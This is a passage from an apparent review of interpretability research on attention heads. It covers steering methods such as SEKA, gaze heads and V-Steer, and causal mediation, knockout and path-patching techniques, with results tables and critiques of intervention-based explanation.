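4. They measure how far each head's keys move between the relevant and irrelevant questions, and edit only the heads where the movement exceeds a threshold. The largest movements are in the middle and late layers.

When the model runs, SEKA changes the key of each marked token $j$ and leaves the other keys alone:

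$$k_j' = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)$$

The numbers $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength of the edit. Keys affect only the attention scores, so within an edited head this method can work only by changing the attention pattern. Li and colleagues use this to distinguish it from methods that change hidden states, writing that "we control where the model looks". The control is looser than PASTA's because the change in score can be negative for some queries, so the equation does not guarantee that a marked token gets more attention.

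Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma3 on CounterFact, Bias in Bios and the pronoun task. They compared SEKA with an ordinary prompt, a prompt with asterisks, PASTA, and SPA, a method that adjusts the model's output scores directly. They also tested random projections in place of the learned ones, with and without the head filter. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

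| Task | Ordinary prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SPA | SEKA | Random projections | Random projections, no head filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 69.3 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| Bias in Bios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 37.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 74.9 |
| Pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 72.6 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 80.5 |

SEKA did about as well as PASTA or better on every task here, and added 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 1.03 for PASTA. This model had little room to improve on the pronoun task. But in Gemma3-4B, which ignored asterisks, SEKA raised the pronoun score from 41.3 to 81.5, and a variant that adapts its projections to each query raised it to 93.8.

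On CounterFact, the random projections did nearly as well as the learned ones, so in this model the gain can't depend much on having found directions that represent relevance. This is probably because a random projection still keeps part of each key. Adding that part back lengthens the key roughly in its own direction, which strengthens whatever match with the query already existed. The learned directions matter more in Gemma3-12B, where SEKA scored 98.9 on CounterFact and the random projections scored 63.1.

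Li and colleagues also showed that the effect of steering depends on where the marked text is. Models often miss an answer in the middle of a long prompt but find it at the beginning or end. Qwen3 models showed this dip in accuracy when given 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Steering towards roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth passage turned the dip into a peak. Steering towards all 30 passages did not, and sometimes made the dip slightly worse. PASTA generally made the models less accurate on this task than they were without steering.

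### Gaze heads

*Gaze Heads* gives the most striking demonstration, using images. Gandikota and Bau asked which heads in a vision-language model attend to the part of an image the model is describing, and whether redirecting those heads changes the description. They used comic strips because the panels make it clear where the model should be attending.

Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has 1,152 heads in the part that produces text. They joined six panels from a comic into one image and asked six questions about it, one for each panel ("What is happening in the k-th panel from the left?"). For each question, they added up the attention weight that a head gave to each panel from the last token of the prompt. This gives every head a six-by-six table $A$, with the panel in the question as the row and the panel the head attended to as the column. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

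$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head scores highly only if it gives much of its attention to the image and moves that attention to the panel in the question. Gandikota and Bau averaged the scores over 500 strips and called the top 100 heads "gaze heads". Most are in layers 20 to 28. In an earlier experiment, adding a "read in reverse" direction to the residual stream in those layers made the model count panels from the right.

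The heads also behaved as expected when the prompt didn't ask about a particular panel. As the model described a strip in order, their attention stayed on the first panel during its description, moved to the second within a few tokens of the text doing so, and continued this way to the last panel. When the prompt asked for the reverse order, their attention moved through the panels in reverse. A hundred randomly chosen heads showed neither pattern.

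To redirect the model, Gandikota and Bau changed the attention scores in only the 100 gaze heads, adding a bias of $+\delta$ to the scores of the target panel's image tokens and $-\delta$ to those of every other panel. They set $\delta$ to 10,000, which is effectively infinite. They added no bias to text tokens, but because of the softmax, a bias this large also removes nearly all the attention those heads would have given to the text.

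They tested the edit on 500 new strips, targeting each panel in turn, for 3,000 trials. The question task asked for the main event in the strip, and the narration task asked what was happening in "this panel" without saying which. Another AI model then picked the panel that best matched each answer, and incoherent answers counted as failures. The edited model described the target panel in 83.1% of trials on the question task and 79.4% on the narration task, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. In one strip about a cat, the same question produced six different answers, from discovering a treasure map to exploring space, depending only on which panel the attention heads were directed to.

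Applying the edit to all 1,152 heads produced almost nothing but nonsense and scored 0.9%. As a control, Gandikota and Bau applied it to 100 other heads drawn at random from layers 20 to 35, which scored 14.6%. This is below chance, partly because an answer that barely differs from the unedited one counts as a failure. A second control, drawn from heads with gaze scores below the median, scored 38.6%, more than twice chance. That is far below the gaze heads' score, but it means that some heads with little tendency to track panels can still redirect the model when an edit forces them to.

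Gandikota and Bau also compared the gaze score with two earlier ways of choosing heads. "Image heads" attend unusually strongly to the image as a whole, and "localization heads" focus on a small area of it. The table shows accuracy on the question task as the number of edited heads grows.

| Heads edited | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
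| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The gaze score is clearly the best way to find a small set of heads. With 100 heads, the alternatives also work fairly well, even though only 43 of the image heads and 26 of the localization heads are gaze heads. So the gaze heads are especially effective for this edit, but other sets of heads also work.

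The result doesn't require an infinite bias. Accuracy was 79.8% with $\delta = 10$, though only 33.2% with $\delta = 1$. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question, from 64.7% to 83.1% across five versions. The headline figure is the highest of the five, but in every version accuracy was at least 50 points higher than with random heads.

The target can also change while the model is writing. Gandikota and Bau had the model write 300 tokens and switched the target panel every 50, in a scrambled order. The descriptions closely followed the order of the targets, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though the model still numbered its paragraphs "1, 2, 3". A second AI judge, which was not given the schedule, matched 71.1% of the segments to their target panels. With random heads, the model described the strip from left to right, and the judge matched 16.4%.

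The edit also works outside comics. On ordinary photographs, directing the same heads' attention to an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. Similar head sets redirected Qwen3-VL models of other sizes and three models from other families, with peak accuracies between 62.7% and 72.9%. Two LLaVA models reached 35% to 39%, and Bunny-3B reached 8.3%. The developers of the LLaVA and Bunny models kept the image encoder fixed while training the rest of the model. Gandikota and Bau suspect that this is why these models lack gaze heads, but they have not tested it in a controlled comparison.

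### Steering what heads carry

Two other studies from 2026 include careful controls for head selection and often come up alongside attention steering, but neither edits attention weights.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, worked on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. The developer might tell the model to answer in English and the user might ask for French. The model should obey the developer, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 6.8% of simple conflicts. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the values at the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those at the user's by 0.25. With $m_j$ as the multiplier, an edited head computes

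$$o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\,(m_j v_j)$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ in that head don't change. Scaling a value has the same effect on the sum as scaling its weight without rescaling the row afterwards, so the contributions of all other positions stay the same.

For each attention head, V-Steer estimates how much each instruction, through that head, directly supports the first word the model was about to write. It edits the heads through which the user's instruction supports that word more than the developer's does. Groups of heads in these models share values, so the edit affects a whole group if any head in it meets this condition.

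Editing the selected heads raised obedience to the developer from 6.8% to 83.5%. Editing the heads the method rejected gave 5.4%, so those heads did not help. Editing a random half of all heads, which should include about half of the selected ones, gave 58.6%. Editing all heads gave 83.9%, slightly better than the selection, but 0.29% of answers were repetitive instead of 0.02%. Editing every head ruined the results for the comic strips, probably because it made each head take information from only one panel. By contrast, V-Steer changes the balance between two instructions without changing what each head takes from the rest of the prompt.

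Zeng and colleagues tried PASTA's reweighting on the same conflicts, using either their selected heads or all heads. It reached 58% to 79%, depending on the setting, and V-Steer did better in every setting. A simpler version of V-Steer, which boosts the developer's entire message and suppresses the user's, showed a tradeoff between control and performance on other tasks. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6, a drop one might expect because the edit also suppresses the question. With weaker suppression, the score fell only to 64.2, and the model still obeyed the developer in 60.6% of conflicts.

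Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, edited the outputs of attention heads, after the attention weights had been applied. They wanted to make vision-language models better at identifying whether one object is to the left of, above or in front of another. Using pairs of images in which two objects swap places, they patched each head's output from one image into a run on the other and measured how far the answer shifted towards the one for the first image. They then removed the highest-ranking heads together. Removing one head from Gemma3-4B, seven from Ministral3-3B or twelve from InternVL3.5-4B typically eliminated at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When they removed heads in random order, the same reduction took 91, 208 and 576 heads, respectively.

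For each of these heads, the steering edit uses its average output $\mu$ and a direction $v$ of length 1 that separates opposite answers, such as left and right:

$$h' = h + 2.75\,\big[(h - \mu)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

This edit multiplies the head's existing bias towards one answer by 3.75. It can't supply an answer that the head has no evidence for, and it did not help in tests where Gemma was guessing between front and behind. Average accuracy across all the directional tests rose by 7.9 points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which was already right 96.5% of the time. Applying the same edit to the same number of random heads changed accuracy by 0.1, −0.4 and −0.1 points, respectively.

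Stöhr and colleagues compared their edit with two methods that do change attention, ScalingVis and AdaptVis, which rescale attention to the image in every head. Both methods raised Gemma's accuracy by 4.1 points but had little effect on the other two models. Some of their apparent success came from making the model divide its answers more evenly between the two options. On one front-or-behind test, for example, both methods raised Gemma's F1 score by 8.4 points while its accuracy fell slightly.

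### Head selection and mechanism

The three studies with random-head controls edit different parts of the attention equation, and the table puts their results side by side.

| Study | What the edit changes | Measure | No edit | Selected heads | Random heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaze Heads* | Attention scores | Answers about the target panel (%) | 16.7 by chance | 83.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
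| Zeng and colleagues | Values | Obedience to the developer (%) | 6.8 | 83.5 | 58.6 | 83.9 |
| Stöhr and colleagues, Gemma3-4B | Head outputs | Average accuracy (%) | 69.4 | 77.3 | 69.5 | not tested |

Together with the results on marked text, this strongly supports the practical claim that researchers can reliably control what a model reports by editing a limited set of heads. The result depends heavily on which heads they choose. The gap between 83.1% and 14.6% would be hard to explain as the general effect of disturbing a hundred heads.

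But comparing one set of heads with another doesn't show how an edit works in the heads where it succeeds. The gaze edit moves attention to the target panel from both the other panels and the text. The random-head control applies the same shift to different heads, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. Das examined this problem with a similar edit in audio models. Successful steering also doesn't show that poor attention caused the original failure. Zeng and colleagues present an attention map in which a model pays little attention to the developer's instruction, and they suggest that this is part of the cause. But their method largely corrects the failure without changing the attention weights in the heads it edits.

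The evidence that unedited models rely on these heads varies in strength. Gaze heads follow the description as the model writes it, which makes it plausible that the model normally relies on them, but Gandikota and Bau call this evidence correlational. Stöhr and colleagues have better evidence for their heads, since ablating them destroyed the ability. When they kept only the top-ranked heads and ablated the rest, they had to keep at least 71% of all heads for performance to reach half its normal level. So the few heads they steer are necessary, but they depend on a process spread across most of the model.

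Most of these tasks also require the model to select something already in its input, such as the newer of two facts, one panel of six, or one of two instructions. Selection is harder to separate from inference in the attention edits that other researchers have applied to logic problems. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the attention heads they studied form "stable and causally meaningful" circuits for deciding whose instructions take priority.

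## The view that a causal claim must trace the path of the effect

Some interpretability researchers hold that a causal claim requires measuring how an edit's effect gets from the edited heads to the answer. On their view, anyone who says an edit works because the model now attends to the right evidence should measure how much of the effect passes through that change in attention and how much takes another route. The steering studies compared sets of heads, which doesn't measure the path of the effect.

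People who hold this view mainly use causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), and explained it with a drug trial. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Comparing patients with and without the drug measures its direct effect and its effect through aspirin together. To measure the direct effect alone, a doctor would have to give a patient the drug but hold their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. The doctor can't know that amount, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can separate direct from indirect effects in a language model, because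 they can run the same text repeatedly and overwrite any internal value.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take two runs of a model, a baseline $x_0$ and a changed run $x_1$. The change can be a different word in the prompt, or an edit that the researcher switches on. Write $M(x)$ for the value the mediator takes in run $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the output of run $x$ when the researcher sets the mediator to $m$. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

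$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

To measure the total effect, the researcher makes the change and lets everything else respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher makes the change but holds the mediator at its baseline value, so any remaining effect doesn't go through the mediator. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the input at baseline and gives only the mediator the value it would have had after the change. If the change is a steering vector and the mediator is the attention patterns in later layers, the indirect effect is the effect the vector has by changing how much those layers attend to each token.

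### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared two continuations: "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which implies the farmer. Their measure $y$ is the probability of the continuation that goes against the gender stereotype ("was screaming") divided by the probability of the one that fits it. They then replaced "she" with "he". A biased model will now lean more towards the farmer, which raises $y$. They expressed each effect as a proportion of the baseline:

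$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{he}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1$$

Vig and colleagues treated attention weights as the mediators. They recorded a head's weights on a text with one pronoun and imposed them on a run with the other pronoun.

| Run | Pronoun in the text | Attention weights from the run with |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | she | she |
| Total effect | he | he |
| Direct effect | he | she |
| Indirect effect | she | he |

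The model computed everything else as usual from the text it was given, so later layers could respond to the imposed weights.

In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by 25% on average, compared with 7% in a copy with random weights. The 25% covers only 87 of 160 prompts, because Vig and colleagues left out those with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of the rest. Over all 160 prompts, the average was 11.5%.

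They imposed the weights one head at a time, then in groups, then in all 144 heads at once. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. A search that added the most useful head at each step took its first six from layers 4 and 5. One influential head attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after that candidate, and a third to the other person. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so some contributions in the full set cancel out.

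The individual heads' indirect effects added up to nearly the joint effect, with a gap of 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model. Separate effects do not always add up this way. In a related test on single neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, so testing neurons only one at a time would have missed nearly all of the joint effect.

When Vig and colleagues changed all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, so attention carried most of the pronoun's influence on the continuation. The rest may come from the pronoun itself, for instance if "he" makes "was caring" less likely whoever the sentence is about. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is highly non-linear.

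### A share that depends on the direction of the test

Attention multiplies weights by values, and a product doesn't generally split into separate contributions from each. Suppose a head reads one position and outputs the attention weight times the value. In the clean run, the weight is 0.8 and the value is 1. In the corrupted run, where a researcher has changed the prompt to spoil the answer, the weight is 0.2 and the value is 0.5.

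| Weight | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (clean) | 1 (clean) | 0.8 |
| 0.8 (clean) | 0.5 (corrupted) | 0.4 |
| 0.2 (corrupted) | 1 (clean) | 0.2 |
| 0.2 (corrupted) | 0.5 (corrupted) | 0.1 |

The total effect is 0.7. Restoring only the attention pattern in the corrupted run raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, a recovery of 0.3, or 43% of the total. Corrupting only the pattern in the clean run lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of 0.6, or 86%. Both tests use the same model, prompts and mediator.

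The two figures differ because part of the effect needs both changes. Restoring the weight alone adds 0.3, restoring the value alone adds 0.1, and the other 0.3 appears only when both are restored. This joint part equals the change in weight times the change in value, $0.6 \times 0.5$. The pattern's measured effect includes none of it when the test starts from the corrupted run and all of it when the test starts from the clean run. Both tests are legitimate. The 43% is the share of the lost output that repairing attention alone would restore, and the 86% is the share that damaging attention alone would remove. If a report says "attention carries 86% of the effect" without giving the direction, readers can't tell which of these was measured.

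Direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if changing the mediator has the same effect in both runs:

$$Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_1, M(x_0)) = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.3. Vig and colleagues checked this condition for every head and example in GPT-2 small. A line fitted to the two sides had a slope of 1.04, so on average they were nearly equal. The fit explained 78% of the variation. In one outlier, the effect was 0.60 in one direction and 1.07 in the other.

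Their choice of prompts probably helped. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a pronoun cannot affect the words before it. The values a head reads at "nurse" and "farmer" are therefore identical in both runs, and only the weights differ, except at the pronoun's own position. Researchers who change the words the head reads, for example by swapping a persuasive passage for a neutral one, cannot expect the effects to add up as closely.

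### Blocking a route between positions

Attention knockout tests a route without a second prompt. Besides blocking attention to the subject, as described earlier, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the other words of each sentence, such as "is owned by". This cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and the drop came in earlier layers than when they blocked attention to the subject. From these and further tests, they proposed that early MLPs add facts to the subject's last token, the relation then reaches the end of the sentence, and attention heads then extract the right fact from the subject. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

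Knockout is good evidence about whether information moves directly between two positions, but a small effect doesn't show that the information never got from one to the other. It could have moved in a layer outside the blocked window, or through a word in between. Blocking attention to one position also shifts that attention to other positions, which can itself change the output.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used a control that deals with much of this second problem. They studied multiple-choice questions such as whether a festival should invite a Chinese or a white American presenter to speak on feng shui, with "either" as option (c). The benchmark treats the Chinese presenter as the right choice, though Floro and Benedetto say their results don't depend on whether it is. They measured how far the model leans towards "either":

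$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

In the mismatch version, an unrelated identity replaces the related one. A large negative $\Delta S$ means the model is much more willing to choose someone when one of the people has a cultural link to the topic. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the average was −3.45, so such a link multiplied the odds of choosing someone by about 31.

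Floro and Benedetto picked the two or three heads per model whose attention from the identities to the cultural item best distinguished match from mismatch prompts. They then blocked these heads from reading the item at the positions of the related identity. In instruction-tuned models, this reduced the size of $\Delta S$ by 12% to 24%. As a control, they blocked the same heads from reading the item at the positions of the unrelated identity. This also redirects attention, but it increased the size of $\Delta S$ by 5% to 6%, so the reduction cannot be a general result of disturbing these heads or redirecting their attention. They also repeated the main experiment on random heads from the same layers, 100 times per model, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of the chosen heads.

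This route is well supported, but it accounts for a minority of the effect. Even in Mistral-7B, where the knockout made the most difference, the factor fell only from 31 to about 14. The model must have other ways to use the link between identity and topic.

Knockout can also show that an effect does not pass through the layers with the heaviest attention. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compressed long passages into a single vector and placed it in front of the model's input. The vector drew 20% to 60% of the attention in intermediate layers and made the models worse at other tasks. Performance recovered when they blocked attention to the vector in the early layers, while the late layers that gave it the most attention had little causal effect. They concluded that the concentration of attention was a symptom of the damage, rather than causing it by taking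 attention away from the text.

### Path patching from one head to another

Knockout tests a link between positions, while path patching tests a link between two heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model has to avoid repeating "John". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023) extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths.

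Near the end of the model, a head known as 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) attends from the final "to" to "Mary" and copies the name into the output. An earlier head, 8.6, also writes to the position of "to". Suppose a researcher suspects that 8.6 makes 9.9 attend to Mary rather than John by changing its query. Path patching tests this as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
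2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with three different names, so that no name repeats. Record the output of 8.6 at "to".
3. Run the original prompt with the corrupted output of 8.6 in place, and hold all other heads at the outputs from step 1. Record the query that 9.9 now computes at "to".
4. Run the original prompt again and change only the query of 9.9, using the one from step 3. Let every later component respond.
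5. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. The usual measure is the difference between their logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the effect from passing through them. This matters little for heads 8.6 and 9.9, which are in neighbouring layers, but more for heads further apart, which have many others between them. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so their "direct" path includes any effect that passes through an MLP.

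Step 4 identifies the role of attention. If replacing the output of 8.6 changes the residual stream at "to" by $\Delta$, and we leave aside normalisation, the score that 9.9 gives to position $j$ changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{(W_Q \Delta) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The keys and values of 9.9 are unchanged, and a query acts only through the attention scores, so any effect in step 5 must pass through the attention pattern of 9.9. The researcher could instead patch the values to measure the effect through the content that 9.9 copies. Ablating 8.6 would show that 8.6 matters but would combine its effects on every later component.

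Wang and colleagues found that head 8.6 belongs to a small group of heads that work this way. When they patched the paths from this group into the queries of the name-copying heads, the name-copying heads attended less to Mary and more to John. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that such heads pass on the signal to ignore a name by writing into a small set of directions in the residual stream that later heads read. In GPT-2, one three-dimensional subspace stores positions in a list. Long lists crowd this subspace, which helps explain why the model copies the wrong item from them.

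Path patching gives much better evidence for a named pathway than comparing sets of heads does. But it tests only links that a researcher has already proposed, using a particular corrupted prompt, and each link needs several runs.

### Finding the features that direct attention

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella take a head that attends from one token to another and ask which earlier components made it do so. They look for the smallest sets of components and residual stream directions such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written in those directions.

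The mathematics starts from the attention score. Singular value decomposition splits the product of a head's query and key matrices into pairs of directions, $u_k$ for the position that attends and $v_k$ for the position it attends to:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pair $k$ and absorbs the factor $\sqrt{d}$. Each $x_i$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score also splits by component. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) had earlier found that the features heads use to coordinate in GPT-2 small can often be represented with only a few of these directions.

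The softmax is the difficult part, because it makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. The 2025 method replaced the weight with a simpler measure, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. This can overstate the effect of components that barely affect attention. Suppose the chosen token has a score of 4 and three others have 5, 0 and 0. A component that adds 1 to the two highest scores raises the simpler measure by 0.67, but it raises the attention weight only from 26.6% to 26.8%.

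Franco, Rohr and colleagues fixed this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) by using the softmax itself. They treated each combination of one component and one direction as a separate candidate and removed the most influential candidates until the attention weight fell below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the average traced circuit shrank from 639 links to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. By the new test, most links in the older traces were not needed to explain where the heads attended.

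Their traces also show that two prompts can use the same heads in different ways. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working", that feature would pick out the wrong person. Head 9.9 still finds the answer, but its input at "to" points in a largely opposite direction and is described in terms of more general cues about repeated structure. A researcher who averaged over both orders would find head 9.9 in each and could easily report a single pathway.

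The descriptions are tentative. A language model wrote them and another judged them, and 63% passed a statistical test against random text in GPT-2 small, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace causes back through MLPs, so it can show that an MLP directed a head's attention but not what caused the MLP to do so. Most of the evidence concerns attention rather than the model's answers, although Franco and colleagues did remove some of the features from the running model, and this often changed its performance on the task.

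### Heads for abstract reasoning

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applied mediation to a task that requires a rule, which takes more reasoning than completing a sentence with the right name. Llama3-70B sees two examples of a pattern made from random words and has to complete a third. For instance, after "door leaf door" and "sky pen sky", it should complete "cup road" with "cup". This is the ABA rule. The alternative is ABB, where the second word is repeated instead of the first. The model was right 95% of the time.

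Yang and colleagues proposed three stages. Early heads label each word by its role in the pattern (A or B), middle heads predict the role that comes next, and late heads look up the word that has this role. To find the heads that handle roles, they patched head outputs from a second prompt in which the same words play different roles:

| Prompt | Examples | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
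| Original (ABA) | door leaf door, sky pen sky | cup road | cup |
| Source of the patch (ABB) | leaf door door, pen sky sky | road cup | cup |
| Original with patched heads | door leaf door, sky pen sky | cup road | road, if the heads carry roles |

This is an unusually good choice of prompts. Both prompts have the answer "cup", so a head that simply carried the answer from one to the other would leave the result unchanged. The model should move towards "road" only if the patched output says which role comes next. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far it shifted the logits:

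$$s = \big[f^*(\text{road}) - f^*(\text{cup})\big] - \big[f(\text{road}) - f(\text{cup})\big]$$

where $f$ gives the logits in the original run and $f^*$ those after patching. A fairly small number of heads scored highly, in early layers for assigning roles and in middle layers for predicting them. A similar test that swapped the words but kept the rule identified the late heads.

Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads in order of their scores, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate nearly all of them to get the same result. They describe the three groups as sufficient and necessary. The evidence for necessity is strong, though random heads would have been a harder comparison than heads chosen for having the least effect. "Sufficient" here means that patching the heads shifts the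 answer as predicted, not that the heads could do the task without the rest of the model. Other sets of heads may also be able to do the task. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models contain several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads.

The study provides less evidence about attention patterns. Yang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs and only observed the patterns, which looked as predicted. In ABA prompts, for example, the early heads attended from the third word of each example to the first. But a head's output can also change because the content it carries changes. Under the proposed mechanism, the early heads' patterns detect which words are the same, while their values carry only positions. If so, patching the patterns alone should reproduce most of the effect. Tests could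 also freeze the patterns and check whether most of the effect disappears.

### Dependence on the corrupted prompt, the measure and the replacement

Critics of patching object that its results depend on the researcher's choice of corrupted prompt, output metric, and replacement for a removed value. They are right, although the dependence on the prompt is often useful.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched the outputs of attention and MLP layers between pairs of arithmetic questions. When the questions had different numbers and different results, attention in layers 11 to 18 of GPT-J and MLPs around layer 20 both had large effects at the last position. When the numbers differed but the result was the same, as in 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of those MLPs dropped sharply, while attention mattered in much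 the same layers. They concluded that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question and the MLPs compute the result. Neither set of pairs would have shown this by itself. An indirect effect always depends on how the prompts differ, so a claim about a pathway has to specify that difference.

The choice of measure can change which heads look important. Logits and probabilities often give different results when the model is confident. If a patch lowers the logit difference between two answers from 6 to 4, the probability of the preferred one falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. A drop from 1 to −1, which is the same size, lowers it from 73% to 27%. The main findings have held up fairly well under other measures. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three others and got similar patterns across heads and layers, and Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a second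 measure. But Vig and colleagues had more trouble with BERT-type models, which don't assign a single obvious probability to a phrase. In BERT-large, the total effect ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across six ways of scoring the continuations, and a few heads stood out under only some of them.

The replacement value matters just as much. In the worked example, changing the weight in the clean run from 0.8 to 0.2, its value in the corrupted run, lowers the output by 0.6. Setting it to 0 lowers the output by 0.8, more than the total effect, and setting it to 0.5, the average of the two runs, lowers the output by 0.3. Zero is the least natural of these choices if the head never assigns a weight of 0 in normal use.

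Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, proposed a replacement closer to what heads do when idle. They let a position attend only to itself and the first token, which together already received 64% to 80% of the attention in six models. The head then cannot bring in information from other positions, and the attention that a knockout would spread over the rest of the text goes to the usual attention sink instead. Applying this to the later layers raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" from 50.5% to 67.8%. Skipping the later layers, which also removes their MLPs, raised it only to 53.6%. Both improved scores use the starting layer that worked best.

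The method of removal may also affect conclusions about which parts of a model store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) argues that an earlier technique did not suppress attention enough to measure its contribution. Using a knockout that blocks each module's output instead, it found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models. Geva and colleagues had concluded that early MLPs play the main role there in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different models as well as different methods.

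Tracing a path is still useful, but these problems limit what a single number can establish. A finding that holds across several measures and replacements, such as the concentration of GPT-2's gender effect in the middle layers, deserves more confidence than an exact percentage from one setting. Even then, the intervention itself may change the mechanism, by triggering self-repair or activating pathways that are dormant in normal use.

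## The view that an intervention changes the mechanism it measures

Some critics doubt that editing attention can reveal how the unedited model works. Changing one part of a network also alters how later parts behave, so the measured effect is partly an artifact of the intervention. The most radical critics conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations at all. More moderate critics, most of whom use interventions themselves, have found that ablation and patching make predictable errors, hiding components that the model relies on and making unused ones look important.

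### The demand for a surgical intervention

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) made the radical argument in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They relied on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, in which an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its cause had been different. To learn this, a researcher must intervene surgically, changing one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, the researcher must hold B fixed to isolate A's direct effect on C.

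Grimsley and colleagues applied this standard to the experiments in which Jain and Wallace replaced attention weights and Serrano and Smith set them to zero. They judged neither experiment surgical, because attention is only one part of a larger system and receives its input from earlier layers. They also argued that no surgical test is possible when one variable affects another only through intermediate variables, because holding those variables fixed blocks the effect. They concluded that attention is not explanation "by definition" and advised researchers to look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

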